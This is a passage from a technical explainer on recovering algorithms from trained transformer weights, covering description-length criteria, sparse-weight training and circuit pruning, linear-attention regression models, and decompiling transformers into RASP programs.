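Three levels give the shortest description. The sum must include both the network's length and its misfit to the data, as *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) shows for networks that learn strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Minimising only the length produced a network with no hidden units or connections. Minimising only the misfit produced a large network that picked up accidental regularities in the training data. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual penalties on large weights push networks away from perfect solutions they were given at the start,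 whereas minimising description length selects those solutions.

The total also depends on the code. Listing 20 arbitrary positions in a 20-by-20 matrix takes about 111 bits, but if those positions form the diagonal, a code with a short symbol for "the diagonal" needs only a few bits. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (2018) gives the extreme example of √2, which its code would need a gigabyte to describe to high enough precision, although a short program can compute it.

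### When the criteria disagree

The precision of the levels can reverse the result. If each level is stored in 32 bits, a common size for a number, the example takes 78 bits with two levels and 94 with three. Merging 0.50 and 0.95 into 0.65 now gives the shorter description, even though the squared error is 194 times as large. This is mostly a problem for short lists, because in a large matrix many entries share the bits used to store each level.

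The merger would fail a test of prediction error. In the matrix-completion rule, the two levels set the step sizes p and q, and a single level makes them equal. A and C then shrink by the same factor in every direction, so C can't reach zero before A does. In the earlier worked example, with singular values of 1 and 0.1, nine steps left 0.002% of the weak component of C. With both step-size constants set to 1/3, nine steps leave 26%, and each further step removes a third of what remains. Matching the original result would take more than 30 steps. The merged rule loses the main property that Lutz and colleagues proved, which is that the error roughly squares at each step.

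Their own test of the ratio between the step sizes could easily miss this, because they recorded the best result within 200 iterations, and the slower rule would also have converged by then.

In symbolic regression, too, several formulas can each be the most accurate for their complexity, so the researcher needs another rule to choose among them. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) argues that the usual rules have no rigorous justification and can radically change the outcome. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) adds a test of how each formula extrapolates. It selects the simplest formula that passes, but keeps the original choice if none passes or if the new formula's loss is more than ten times the original's.

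Repeated training runs provide another check on attention weights. If a second run of the same model has 0.97 and 0.93 where the first had 0.93 and 0.97, the difference is probably noise, and the fourth level should be removed. A difference that keeps its sign and size over ten runs should get a separate level even if it is small. As with threshold sweeps, unusual held-out inputs are the most useful, because step sizes that matter only on difficult inputs may look interchangeable on easy ones.

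### Should the levels be refitted?

K-means chooses the levels that change the weights least, but these may not be the levels that change the predictions least, so it is reasonable to adjust them after merging. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* describes a cautious version of this, in which the program rounds one constant, fine-tunes the formula, and repeats until rounding no longer reduces the description length.

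Refitted levels can mask a wrong structure by compensating for it. Suppose a researcher mistakenly deletes p from the matrix-completion rule, which leaves plain gradient descent, and then refits q separately in each layer. If every test matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.1, two layers with q = 1 and q = 100 solve the task exactly, because the first removes the strong component of C and the second removes the weak one. The wrong rule then needs only two layers, while the correct one needed nine.

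On a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.2, the same two layers multiply the weak component by

(1 − 1 · 0.04)(1 − 100 · 0.04) = −2.88

so they almost triple it. The refitted levels had memorised the singular values of the test matrices.

It is best to report the reduced model's error before any refitting. If the levels then need adjusting, the researcher should fit them to the trained model's internal states after each layer, not to the correct answers. Fitting to the internal states would have exposed the mistake in the example, because the trained model changes A in the first layer and the refitted rule doesn't. A large improvement from refitting is a reason to re-examine which entries were deleted or merged.

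### Sixteen numbers that remained hard to read

Block averaging cut the dynamical-system models of von Oswald and colleagues from 3,200 numbers per head in each layer to 16. To test whether the compressed weights could be mixed with trained ones, the team trained the model again from the same initial conditions, averaged the new weight products equally with the compressed ones, and measured the averaged model's loss. Averaging barely hurt performance, although two networks that compute similar functions in different ways usually can't be averaged. In the group's earlier regression experiments, averaging a five-layer model with a theoretical construction had increased the error.

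However, the test is less demanding than running the compressed model alone. Averaging the compressed weights with the trained weights halves their difference from the trained weights, which cuts the extra loss to about a quarter near a minimum of the loss. The compressed weights also came from a trained model, not a theory, so the test confirms that little was lost in the averaging but doesn't identify the algorithm.

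The model's size helps explain why the team still found the compressed formula convoluted. The model has four heads in each of six layers, so 16 numbers per head make 384 in total. Each layer is cubic in its input, so six layers can produce a polynomial of degree 3⁶ = 729. By comparison, the matrix-completion model has three numbers per layer, and its layers all follow the same pattern.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes the general point that a short description of the parameters a model uses is only a proxy for a short description of its computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes description length as a measurable objective for explanations of neural networks. It treats checking an explanation as a separate problem.

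### Restricting the matrices to diagonals

Vladymyrov and colleagues simplified the matrices before training instead of afterwards. Each prompt contained 20 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, and the noise level varied from prompt to prompt. The best predictor relies less on the data when the noise is high, so the model has to estimate the noise level as well as the function.

They trained one version with full matrices and another with both products diagonal. Since the ten inputs are interchangeable, each diagonal product needs only two values, one for the inputs and one for the output, so each head has four numbers. Multiplying each VP value by each QK value and summing over heads gives four coefficients per layer, however many heads there are.

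| Coefficient | The scores compare | The layer changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω_xx | inputs | inputs | preconditions the problem |
| ω_yx | inputs | outputs | takes a gradient step |
| ω_yy | outputs | outputs | rescales the outputs according to their size |
| ω_xy | outputs | inputs | adapts later steps to the noise |

The third coefficient is useful because noise makes the outputs larger. If ω_yy is negative, the layer shrinks large outputs more. Vladymyrov and colleagues note that the best predictor is roughly the ordinary least-squares answer multiplied by n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples and σ² is the noise variance. With 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.69 for σ = 3.

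They analysed the fourth coefficient in a simplified two-layer model. There, the effective size of the gradient step is

−ω_yx (1 + ω_xy × sum of squared residuals)

When both coefficients are negative, noisier data lead to a smaller step. The general update formulas also contain a momentum-like term, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones. With ω_xy = 0 in every layer, that term stays at zero.

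Removing the last two coefficients gives GD⁺⁺, the rule that fitted the earlier regression models. On prompts with noise levels spread evenly over a range, the diagonal models matched the full ones, whereas GD⁺⁺ performed about as well as a method that assumes the same noise level for every prompt. In a single-head model, both of these coefficients are proportional to the output entry of the QK product, so setting that entry to zero reduces the algorithm to GD⁺⁺.

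Simplifying the weights could easily remove that entry. Outputs in this task are typically more than three times as large as individual inputs, so an output entry a tenth the size of the input entries would still contribute about a third as much as they do to a typical score between two examples in the first layer. Rounding to the nearest quarter of the main coefficient would set it to zero, and the researcher would identify the algorithm as GD⁺⁺.

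When the noise level in training was always 1 or 3, the full model had lower error on those levels, but the diagonal model did better on levels absent from training. Vladymyrov and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a fundamental difference or an unlucky training run. Someone choosing a predictor for new noise levels might prefer the diagonal model, but it is a worse description of the full model because it doesn't reproduce the full model's failures.

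### How one block turns gradient descent into heavy-ball

*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) is another case where the algorithm's name depends on a few coefficients. The model is a single linear-attention layer that runs repeatedly. At each step it estimates the regression weights, appends the estimate to the prompt as a new token, and uses the longer prompt to produce the next estimate.

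They first trained the model to imitate gradient descent and then trained it further on the true regression weights. The second stage led it to approximate the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum:

w_new = w − αg + β(w − w_previous)

Here g is the gradient, α is the step size and β sets how much of the last change carries over. No training example demonstrated this method. Cai and Cao prove that, under restrictions on the initial weights and the data, the later estimates approach those of heavy-ball with the best possible coefficients, but lag one step behind. In experiments with 12 or 16 inputs and random initial weights, the trained model also closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method.

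The momentum depends on a block of the QK product that compares position codes, which mark the order of the estimates. Each entry in the block sets how much one earlier estimate contributes to the next. In an idealised version with constant α and β, the diagonal entries add βw and the entries one place off the diagonal subtract βw_previous. The trained block had clear off-diagonal entries, while several other blocks were approximately diagonal.

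The table shows how simplifying the idealised block changes the method. The last column assumes a single regression weight, β = 0.2 and a gradient step that removes half the remaining error.

| Part of the block kept | Update | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagonals | w − αg + β(w − w_previous) | correct weight |
| Main diagonal only | w − αg + βw | 1.67 times the correct weight |
| Nothing | w − αg | correct weight |

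Replacing the block with a multiple of the identity, as block averaging does, keeps only the main diagonal and breaks the algorithm. That mistake would be obvious from the predictions. Deleting the whole block is harder to notice because it leaves gradient descent, a valid but slower method. Models trained without position codes, or only on the first stage, also performed like gradient descent.

Prediction error can distinguish gradient descent from heavy-ball only on some prompts. The two methods converge at the same rate when there are far more examples than inputs, so Cai and Cao kept the number of examples proportional to the number of inputs to make the methods behave differently.

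## Training the model so that its weights are already sparse

Researchers can make a model's weights sparse during training, which leaves little to delete or round afterwards. This avoids the risk that deleting weights from a finished model will remove part of what it computes, but the sparse model may learn a different algorithm from the one an ordinary model learns.

The matrix-completion model with only five query and key columns shows how this could happen. Ordinary training gave it a random projection, which mixes all 18 columns. A matrix that selects five of them is also a projection, and in a one-layer model it would work equally well on average, because the training data have no preferred axes within those columns. The magnitudes of the entries add up to 5 for the selector and about 30 for a typical random projection, so a penalty on that sum would favour the selector. Someone reading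 the weights would then correctly conclude that the model samples columns, which the ordinary model doesn't do.

### The L1 penalty

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes to the training error. Near a minimum, the error as a function of one weight w is roughly ½h(w − a)², where a is the value that fits best and h is the curvature. The total to minimise is then

½h(w − a)² + λ|w|

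Suppose a is positive. As w increases from 0, the error initially falls at rate ha, while the penalty rises at rate λ. If ha is smaller than λ, the minimum is at exactly zero. Otherwise it is at a − λ/h. With h = 1 and λ = 0.05, a weight that would have been 0.02 without the penalty becomes 0, and one that would have been 1 becomes 0.95. A penalty on the squares of the weights doesn't make small weights exactly zero, because its slope vanishes as a weight approaches zero. At a comparable strength, it would shrink 0.02 only to 0.019.

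The penalty makes the surviving weights too small, so any step sizes read from them are biased unless training continues without the penalty. Ordinary gradient steps also tend to jump back and forth across zero instead of landing on it. This may be why the minor weights in Hagiwara's first regression model stayed small but nonzero.

The L1 penalty also favours some equivalent weight settings over others. In the earlier two-by-two example, W_Q was diag(2, 1) and W_K was the identity, and rotating both by 30 degrees left every score unchanged. The magnitudes of the weights add up to 5 before the rotation and 6.83 after it, so the L1 penalty is lower for the unrotated version. The squares add up to 7 in both cases, so a penalty on squares is the same for both versions.

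However, the L1 penalty measures the total size of the weights, not how many are nonzero. If two inputs are always equal, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output and the same penalty as weights of 1 and 0. Which solution the penalty favours also depends on which weights it covers. Hagiwara gives an example in which a head has to add up two quantities, a and b, over all tokens. The tokens can hold a and b, or they can hold a and a + b, with a weight of −1 in the head to subtract a. The second version needs an extra nonzero weight in the embedding and another in the head. A penalty on either matrix would favour the first version, but a penalty on the output weights alone would not.

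### Dividing with layer normalisation

Hagiwara's two papers use an L1 penalty to look for a particular algorithm in a very small model. The task is to fit a line with an intercept to 50 noisy examples. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average input and output, V the variance of the inputs, and C the covariance of inputs and outputs. The least-squares prediction at a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Linear attention can compute the averages V and C because they come from sums of products over tokens. The model divides by V using layer normalisation, which it applies to the attention output before the residual connection. The model has two layers with two heads each and represents each token with four numbers.

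Hagiwara's hand-built version makes the spread that normalisation divides by proportional to V. In the second layer, one head writes V and −V into two of a token's four places. The other head writes small multiples of C(u − x̄) into the remaining two. The large entries determine the spread, so normalisation divides the small entries by V/√2.

As an example, take the points (0, 1) and (4, 9) on the line y = 2x + 1, with a query at u = 3. The inputs average 2, the outputs average 5, V is 4 and C is 8. The embedding multiplies inputs and outputs by 0.001 to keep them small.

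| Stage | The query token's four numbers |
|---|---|
| After the embedding | 1, 0.003, 0, 1.411 |
| After layer 1 | 2.414, 0.001, −0.005, 0.004 |
| Written by the heads of layer 2 | 4, 0.0057, −0.0057, −4 |
| The same after normalisation | 1.414, 0.002, −0.002, −1.414 |
| After layer 2 | 3.828, 0.003, −0.007, −1.410 |

The first layer subtracts the averages from the inputs and outputs, and the second adds the slope term. The output weight for the third number is −1,000, which turns −0.007 into the correct answer, 7.

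The division becomes more accurate as the factor of 0.001 shrinks, but the output weight then has to grow, and the L1 penalty discourages large weights. At the strength Hagiwara used in the second paper, an output weight of 1,000 would add 0.01 to the training loss, about 170 times the prediction error of the best trained model.

### The first paper: a partial match

In both papers, Hagiwara trained ten models on 5,000 prompts each, with different data and initial weights. The training target was the least-squares prediction, not the noisy output at the query. The first paper penalised the input and output weights but not the attention matrices.

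The detailed analysis covers one of the two runs in which the normalising factor correlated strongly with 1/V. That model had a mean squared error of 0.00072. Its largest output weight by far multiplied the third entry of the query token, as in the construction. Hagiwara fitted this entry with a weighted sum of ȳ, (C/V)(u − x̄), u − x̄ and a constant. The first two terms had coefficients of −0.244 and −0.225, and the other two coefficients were close to zero. Apart from sign and scale, this is nearly the least-squares formula, in which the first two coefficients are equal.

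The entry's correlation with the least-squares prediction was −0.994, which leaves 1.2% of the variance unexplained. The predictions have a variance of about 2, so the entry alone would give a squared error of around 0.024, more than 30 times the model's actual error. Other output weights must be correcting the entry's error, and Hagiwara acknowledged that this part of the mechanism was unexplained.

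The construction in the first paper also had a flaw. Without a mask, the sums include the query as if it were another example with an output of zero. Hagiwara assumed that the prompt was long enough for this not to matter, but it does matter with 50 examples. To first order, the construction's mean squared error on the training distribution is about 0.01, 14 times the trained model's. The trained model must therefore have done something more than the construction, even in a run that otherwise resembled it.

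### The second paper: masking and non-uniqueness

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, added a mask that keeps the query out of the sums, so the construction works for prompts of any length. Hagiwara penalised only the output weights, with λ = 0.00001. The median error over ten runs fell from about 0.00099 to 0.00011.

Masking did not make the closed-form solution more common. The normalising factor's correlation with 1/V was again above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. One of those two had the lowest error of all, 0.000058, with a correlation of 0.967. But a run with a correlation of 0.355 had an error of 0.000095, and the algorithm in such runs is still unknown.

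For the best run, Hagiwara held the examples fixed and varied the query from −4 to 4. The contribution of the query token's dominant entry changed with the query at the correct slope. The matching entries of the 50 examples contributed a constant. A regression on ten candidate terms gave a more detailed breakdown, part of which appears below.

| Term | Least squares | Whole model | Query's entry | Examples' entries |
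|---|---|---|---|---|
| ȳ | 1 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.951 |
| (C/V)u | 1 | 1.000 | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| (C/V)x̄ | −1 | −1.003 | −0.243 | −0.758 |
| x̄ | 0 | −0.017 | 0.374 | −0.388 |
| ȳ/V | 0 | 0.000 | 0.722 | −0.720 |

The column for the whole model is weak evidence, because the training target was the least-squares prediction and any accurate model would produce the same column. The correlation with 1/V and the split between the entries are better evidence. The query's entry holds the entire answer in the construction, but in the trained model it holds the slope term, almost none of ȳ, and extra terms that the examples' entries cancel.

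Hagiwara attributes these differences to the non-uniqueness of linear attention and concludes that the construction is otherwise valid. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that this run uses normalisation to divide by V and combines the results differently from the construction. The output weights of the 50 examples were almost identical, and Hagiwara argues that the construction's entries, summed with these weights, could supply the missing ȳ and x̄ terms. But in the construction, each example's entry is proportional to its residual, its distance above or below the fitted line. Least-squares residuals add up to zero, so summing them with equal weights would contribute nothing. The trained model must therefore hold different quantities in these places, which a weight symmetry can't explain because it would leave everything the model computes unchanged.

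Hagiwara also considered gradient descent on the slope. With the best learning rate, it reached an error of 0.000061 after four steps, about the same as the trained model. Hagiwara's way of building gradient descent into a transformer needs three layers for two steps, so two layers seem too few for four steps, though another construction might need fewer layers. Prompts with unusual inputs could distinguish the two methods. With a step size that is exact at V = 1, four steps multiply C by 4 − 6V + 4V² − V³ instead of dividing it by V. The two factors nearly agree when V is close to 1, as it was in training, but at V = 3 the polynomial gives −5 instead of 1/3.

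### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models under a direct limit on the number of nonzero weights. The models are in the style of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 numbers per token, and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the same fraction of each matrix's weights, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

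Training starts with dense matrices, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually over the first half of the run. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zero weights, so one can become nonzero again if its next update makes it large enough. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that stop activating on any input.

This procedure selects weights by magnitude. Magnitude was often a poor guide to importance in finished models, but here the model can adapt to each deletion. Unlike the L1 penalty, the limit doesn't shrink the surviving weights, and 50 equal weights count 50 times as much toward the limit as one. The team also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

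Sparsity in every matrix also discourages arbitrary changes of basis, because rotating the model's internal coordinates would fill the embedding and the matrices that use it with nonzero numbers. Some of the simplicity comes from sparse activations, since the models allow only about a quarter of the values at each point inside a layer to be nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses sparse activations alone and leaves the weights dense.

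### Pruning to a circuit

Even a sparse language model has too many connections to read at once. The OpenAI team therefore wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task.

The parts are individual neurons, attention channels (single coordinates of a query, key or value), and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of a token's internal state. Each part has a mask that is either on or off, and a training procedure adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of parts still on. Switching a part off freezes it at its average value over the pretraining data. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The edges of the resulting circuit are the nonzero weights between the remaining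 parts.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit a model uses in one task, closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Each coordinate of a token's internal state is called a channel, and two channels indicate whether the token contains a double or a single quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.

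| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Double-quote and single-quote channels | Neuron that detects any quotation mark | 2 |
| The same two channels | Neuron that detects the type | 2 |
| Each neuron | Its own output channel | 2 |
| Detector's output channel | Key | 1 |
| Type neuron's output channel | Value | 1 |
| Value | Channel that determines the prediction | 1 |

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has nine edges. The final token has a nearly constant positive query, so it attends to the earlier token with a large key, which is the one that opened the string. The tokens in between have small keys and little effect. The attention head copies the opening token's value to the final position, where a positive value leads the model to predict a double quotation mark and a negative value a single one.

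The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit. The team was therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. That seems less likely for their other examples. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 edges, and the team left out further components with another 1,217 edges. Interpreting each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, including some manual pruning.

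In the bracket circuit, one attention head measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete sparse model made this mistake, as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that dense models also rely on an average that long lists dilute, though a different algorithm could also fail on long lists.

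### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

Some of the sixteenfold difference comes from how the team measured size. The pruning removes parts, but the comparison counts edges. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with four inputs per neuron has at most 40. There are still 16 times as many edges to read in the dense model, but this doesn't show that it uses 16 times as many steps.

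Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening it without adding nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. Training on more data lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger and therefore harder to read.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On the H100 chip, the units for dense multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the remaining units about 60 trillion. The team also had to compute gradients for every weight, including those at zero, and keep the matrices dense early in training. They concluded that models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

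The team could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as a challenge.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one and connected them with "bridges", which translate one model's internal state into the other's before every attention and per-token layer.

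The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's final predictions in mixed runs, where the first layers come from one model and the remaining layers from the other. Each mixed run switches models only once, although a model with many layers allows many more combinations.

To test the bridges, the team changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In the quotation-mark task, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark and changed the sparse channel for the type of mark. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A second test tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it began with "while". A line that begins with "while" should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single mark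 had in the first test.

These tests show that the translated change affects the right behaviour, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same connections. The team called the results preliminary.

Factoring the weights of a finished model takes less compute than training a sparse one. Yan and colleagues compared circuits in their factored version of GPT-2 with circuits in the partly trained sparse model on four tasks. The circuits were similar in quality on the tasks about comparing numbers and gendered pronouns. On the other two tasks, completing documentation for code and identifying a person in a sentence, removing the sparse model's circuits had almost no effect or improved its score. The factored model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks. Because the sparse model was only partly trained, this comparison is a weak test of sparse training in general. Yan and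 colleagues also applied their method to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is much larger than any model trained to be sparse so far.

### Describing single weights in words

A task circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can identify when a single weight matters across a model's whole training distribution.

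They sampled nonzero weights from the layers that process each token separately. For each one, they set the weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. One weight's function, for example, returned true at the words "import" and "from".

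To score a description, they restored the weight only where the function was true and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned, then repeated the test, restoring it only where the function was false. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and its function could be true at no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a function that was always true would pass without explaining anything about the weight.

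The strictest test repeated the scoring on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

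The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Drori, who trained them, has separately argued that circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable yet unfaithful to the model. Pythia differs from the sparse models in more than sparsity, so its figure is harder to interpret. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.)

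Part of the gap arises because dense models spread their computations over many weights, so few weights have a large effect individually, and small effects are hard to measure reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. The choice of language model changed some pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

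Most nonzero weights failed even in the best sparse model. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the functions could not express. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, because that token doesn't show whether a string is still open. When the function could also use the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass. The functions could not easily describe grammar, meaning or anything further back in the text.

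Passing the test also shows only limited understanding, because the description covers when a weight matters but not what it does there. In the code model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers of different lengths. This is more detailed than calling the neuron a number detector, but it isn't an update rule. A similar description of the quotation-mark circuit would list where each connection is active, and someone would still have to work out that the connections together copy the opening mark.

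## Reading programs from softmax transformers

The matrix-completion rule came from multiplying out the layer equation, which works because a linear-attention layer computes a polynomial. With softmax attention, multiplying out one layer gives a ratio of sums of exponentials with a term for every token, and a second layer puts those ratios inside new exponentials. Standard transformers also have embeddings and feed-forward layers, which act on each token separately. The resulting formula would be unreadable even if most of the weights were zero.

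Softmax attention is simpler at its extremes. If three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and 10, the last one gets 99.99% of the attention and the head copies that token's contents. If the scores are equal, the head averages all three tokens' contents. Near these extremes, a head selects some positions and combines what they hold. This is more like an instruction in a program than a term in a formula, so the goal becomes reading the transformer as a short program made of such instructions.

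### RASP, a language for attention

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a language for these programs. RASP's main operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

| Operation | Effect | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | marks every pair of positions that meets a condition | attention pattern |
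| aggregate | averages a quantity over the marked positions | weighted sum of contributions |
| elementwise operations | calculate something at each position separately | feed-forward layer |

A program starts with the tokens and their positions, numbered from 0. To reverse a word of n letters, position i has to copy the letter at position n − 1 − i. The program first has to calculate n. Every position averages, over the whole word, a number that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. This gives 1/n, which an elementwise operation inverts. A second attention step then selects the right position and copies its letter:

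flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

| Position | Letter | Average | Length | Position to copy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | y |
| 1 | e | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | e |
| 2 | y | 1/3 | 3 | 0 | h |

The program needs two layers with one head each and reverses a word of any length. Another operation, selector_width, counts how many positions each position selects. If each position in "hello" selects all positions with the same letter, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

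*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from ordinarily trained weights is harder, because training doesn't keep the program's variables separate.

### Rewriting a trained model as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reading programs from softmax transformers. It uses a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which keeps the softmax as a built-in operation. In D-RASP, select produces scores instead of yes-or-no marks, and aggregate takes an average weighted by the softmax of those scores. The algebra then only has to cover what enters and leaves the softmax.

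The method applies to models in the style of GPT-2, which add an embedding of each token to an embedding of its position. Let t be a row of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the token, and let p be the same kind of row for the position. With embedding tables E and P, the model's initial state at that position is tE + pP. The score between positions i and j is then a sum of four terms:

tᵢ(E W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + tᵢ(E W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ

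Each bracket is a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, and it becomes one select line in the program. Multiplying by the embeddings removes the arbitrary internal coordinates, as in the work of Elhage and colleagues.

Attention weights multiply the values linearly, so a head's output depends only on the weighted averages of the t's and of the p's. These averages become two new variables. The feed-forward layer becomes an elementwise operation on all the variables so far, and the next layer repeats the process with a longer list of variables.

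The division in layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme. Huang and colleagues replace it with multiplication by a constant, which they can absorb into the neighbouring matrices. They prove that the translation is exact if this replacement changes nothing. In trained models the replacement is an approximation, so they have to test it on each one.

The translated program can be enormous. In a model with four heads per layer, attention turns each variable into five: the original and one average per head. Splitting the feed-forward layer into a separate function of each variable then doubles the total. A model that starts with two variables therefore has 2,000 by the start of the fourth layer. Each head in that layer needs a select line for every pair of variables, so the four heads need 16 million lines in total.

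### Pruning and naming the operations

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by putting a trainable gate on every connection. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. A closed connection transmits a learned constant instead of its usual signal. The same training also sets the constants that replace the divisions in layer normalisation. The team first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then expands only the surviving ones into separate variables and pairs, to avoid writing out millions of lines.

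Finally, they try to replace each remaining table with a named operation. "k == q" is the identity matrix, which favours positions where the key and query hold the same value. "k == q−1" is the identity matrix shifted by one place, which favours the preceding position. If no named operation preserves the predictions, they optimise the table to have few nonzero entries, all of which are integers. This step resembles the thresholding and rounding of linear-attention matrices, but here the entries refer to tokens and positions.

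In the published programs, named operations replaced 34% of the select tables, 30% of the tables that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps, which can still be easy. In the sorting program, for example, one table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one.

The team counts a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs, and reports the shortest successful program. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program for a one-layer model started at 56 lines and the program for a four-layer model at 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three-step program, which averages the tokens, uses each symbol's share as its output score and applies the softmax.

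### A program for copying a list

One recovered program copies a list of different numbers. The model has two layers with one head each, and the program does the following:

1. At each position, store the preceding token.
2. Find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and copy the number there.
3. Output that number, or an end marker if there is no clear candidate.

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6 and the model has just written its first copied number, 14. The position holding 23 has stored 14 as its preceding token, so the current 14 selects that position and the model outputs 23. Only one position matches because no number appears twice in the list. A special rule handles the separator after the list, where the model has to output the first number. Researchers already knew this matching mechanism from language models, where it is called an induction head, but here the method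 found it automatically.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far to get the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Every string has one start marker, so after n tokens its fraction is 1/n. The program allows another opening bracket if the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's fraction. Long lists diluted the bracket average in OpenAI's weight-sparse code model, but this program avoids that problem because both sides of its comparison are divided by n.

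### Where no short program was found

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theory linked short RASP programs to success on inputs longer than those in training, so the team expected to decompile only models that generalised to longer inputs.

The results mostly agreed. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, the team found models that generalised and had short programs. They found neither on the other three, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Models generalised on 14 of them, and the team could decompile models for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

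The team then trained ten models with different random seeds on each of the eight successful tasks.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of two symbols | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| The same in reverse order | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
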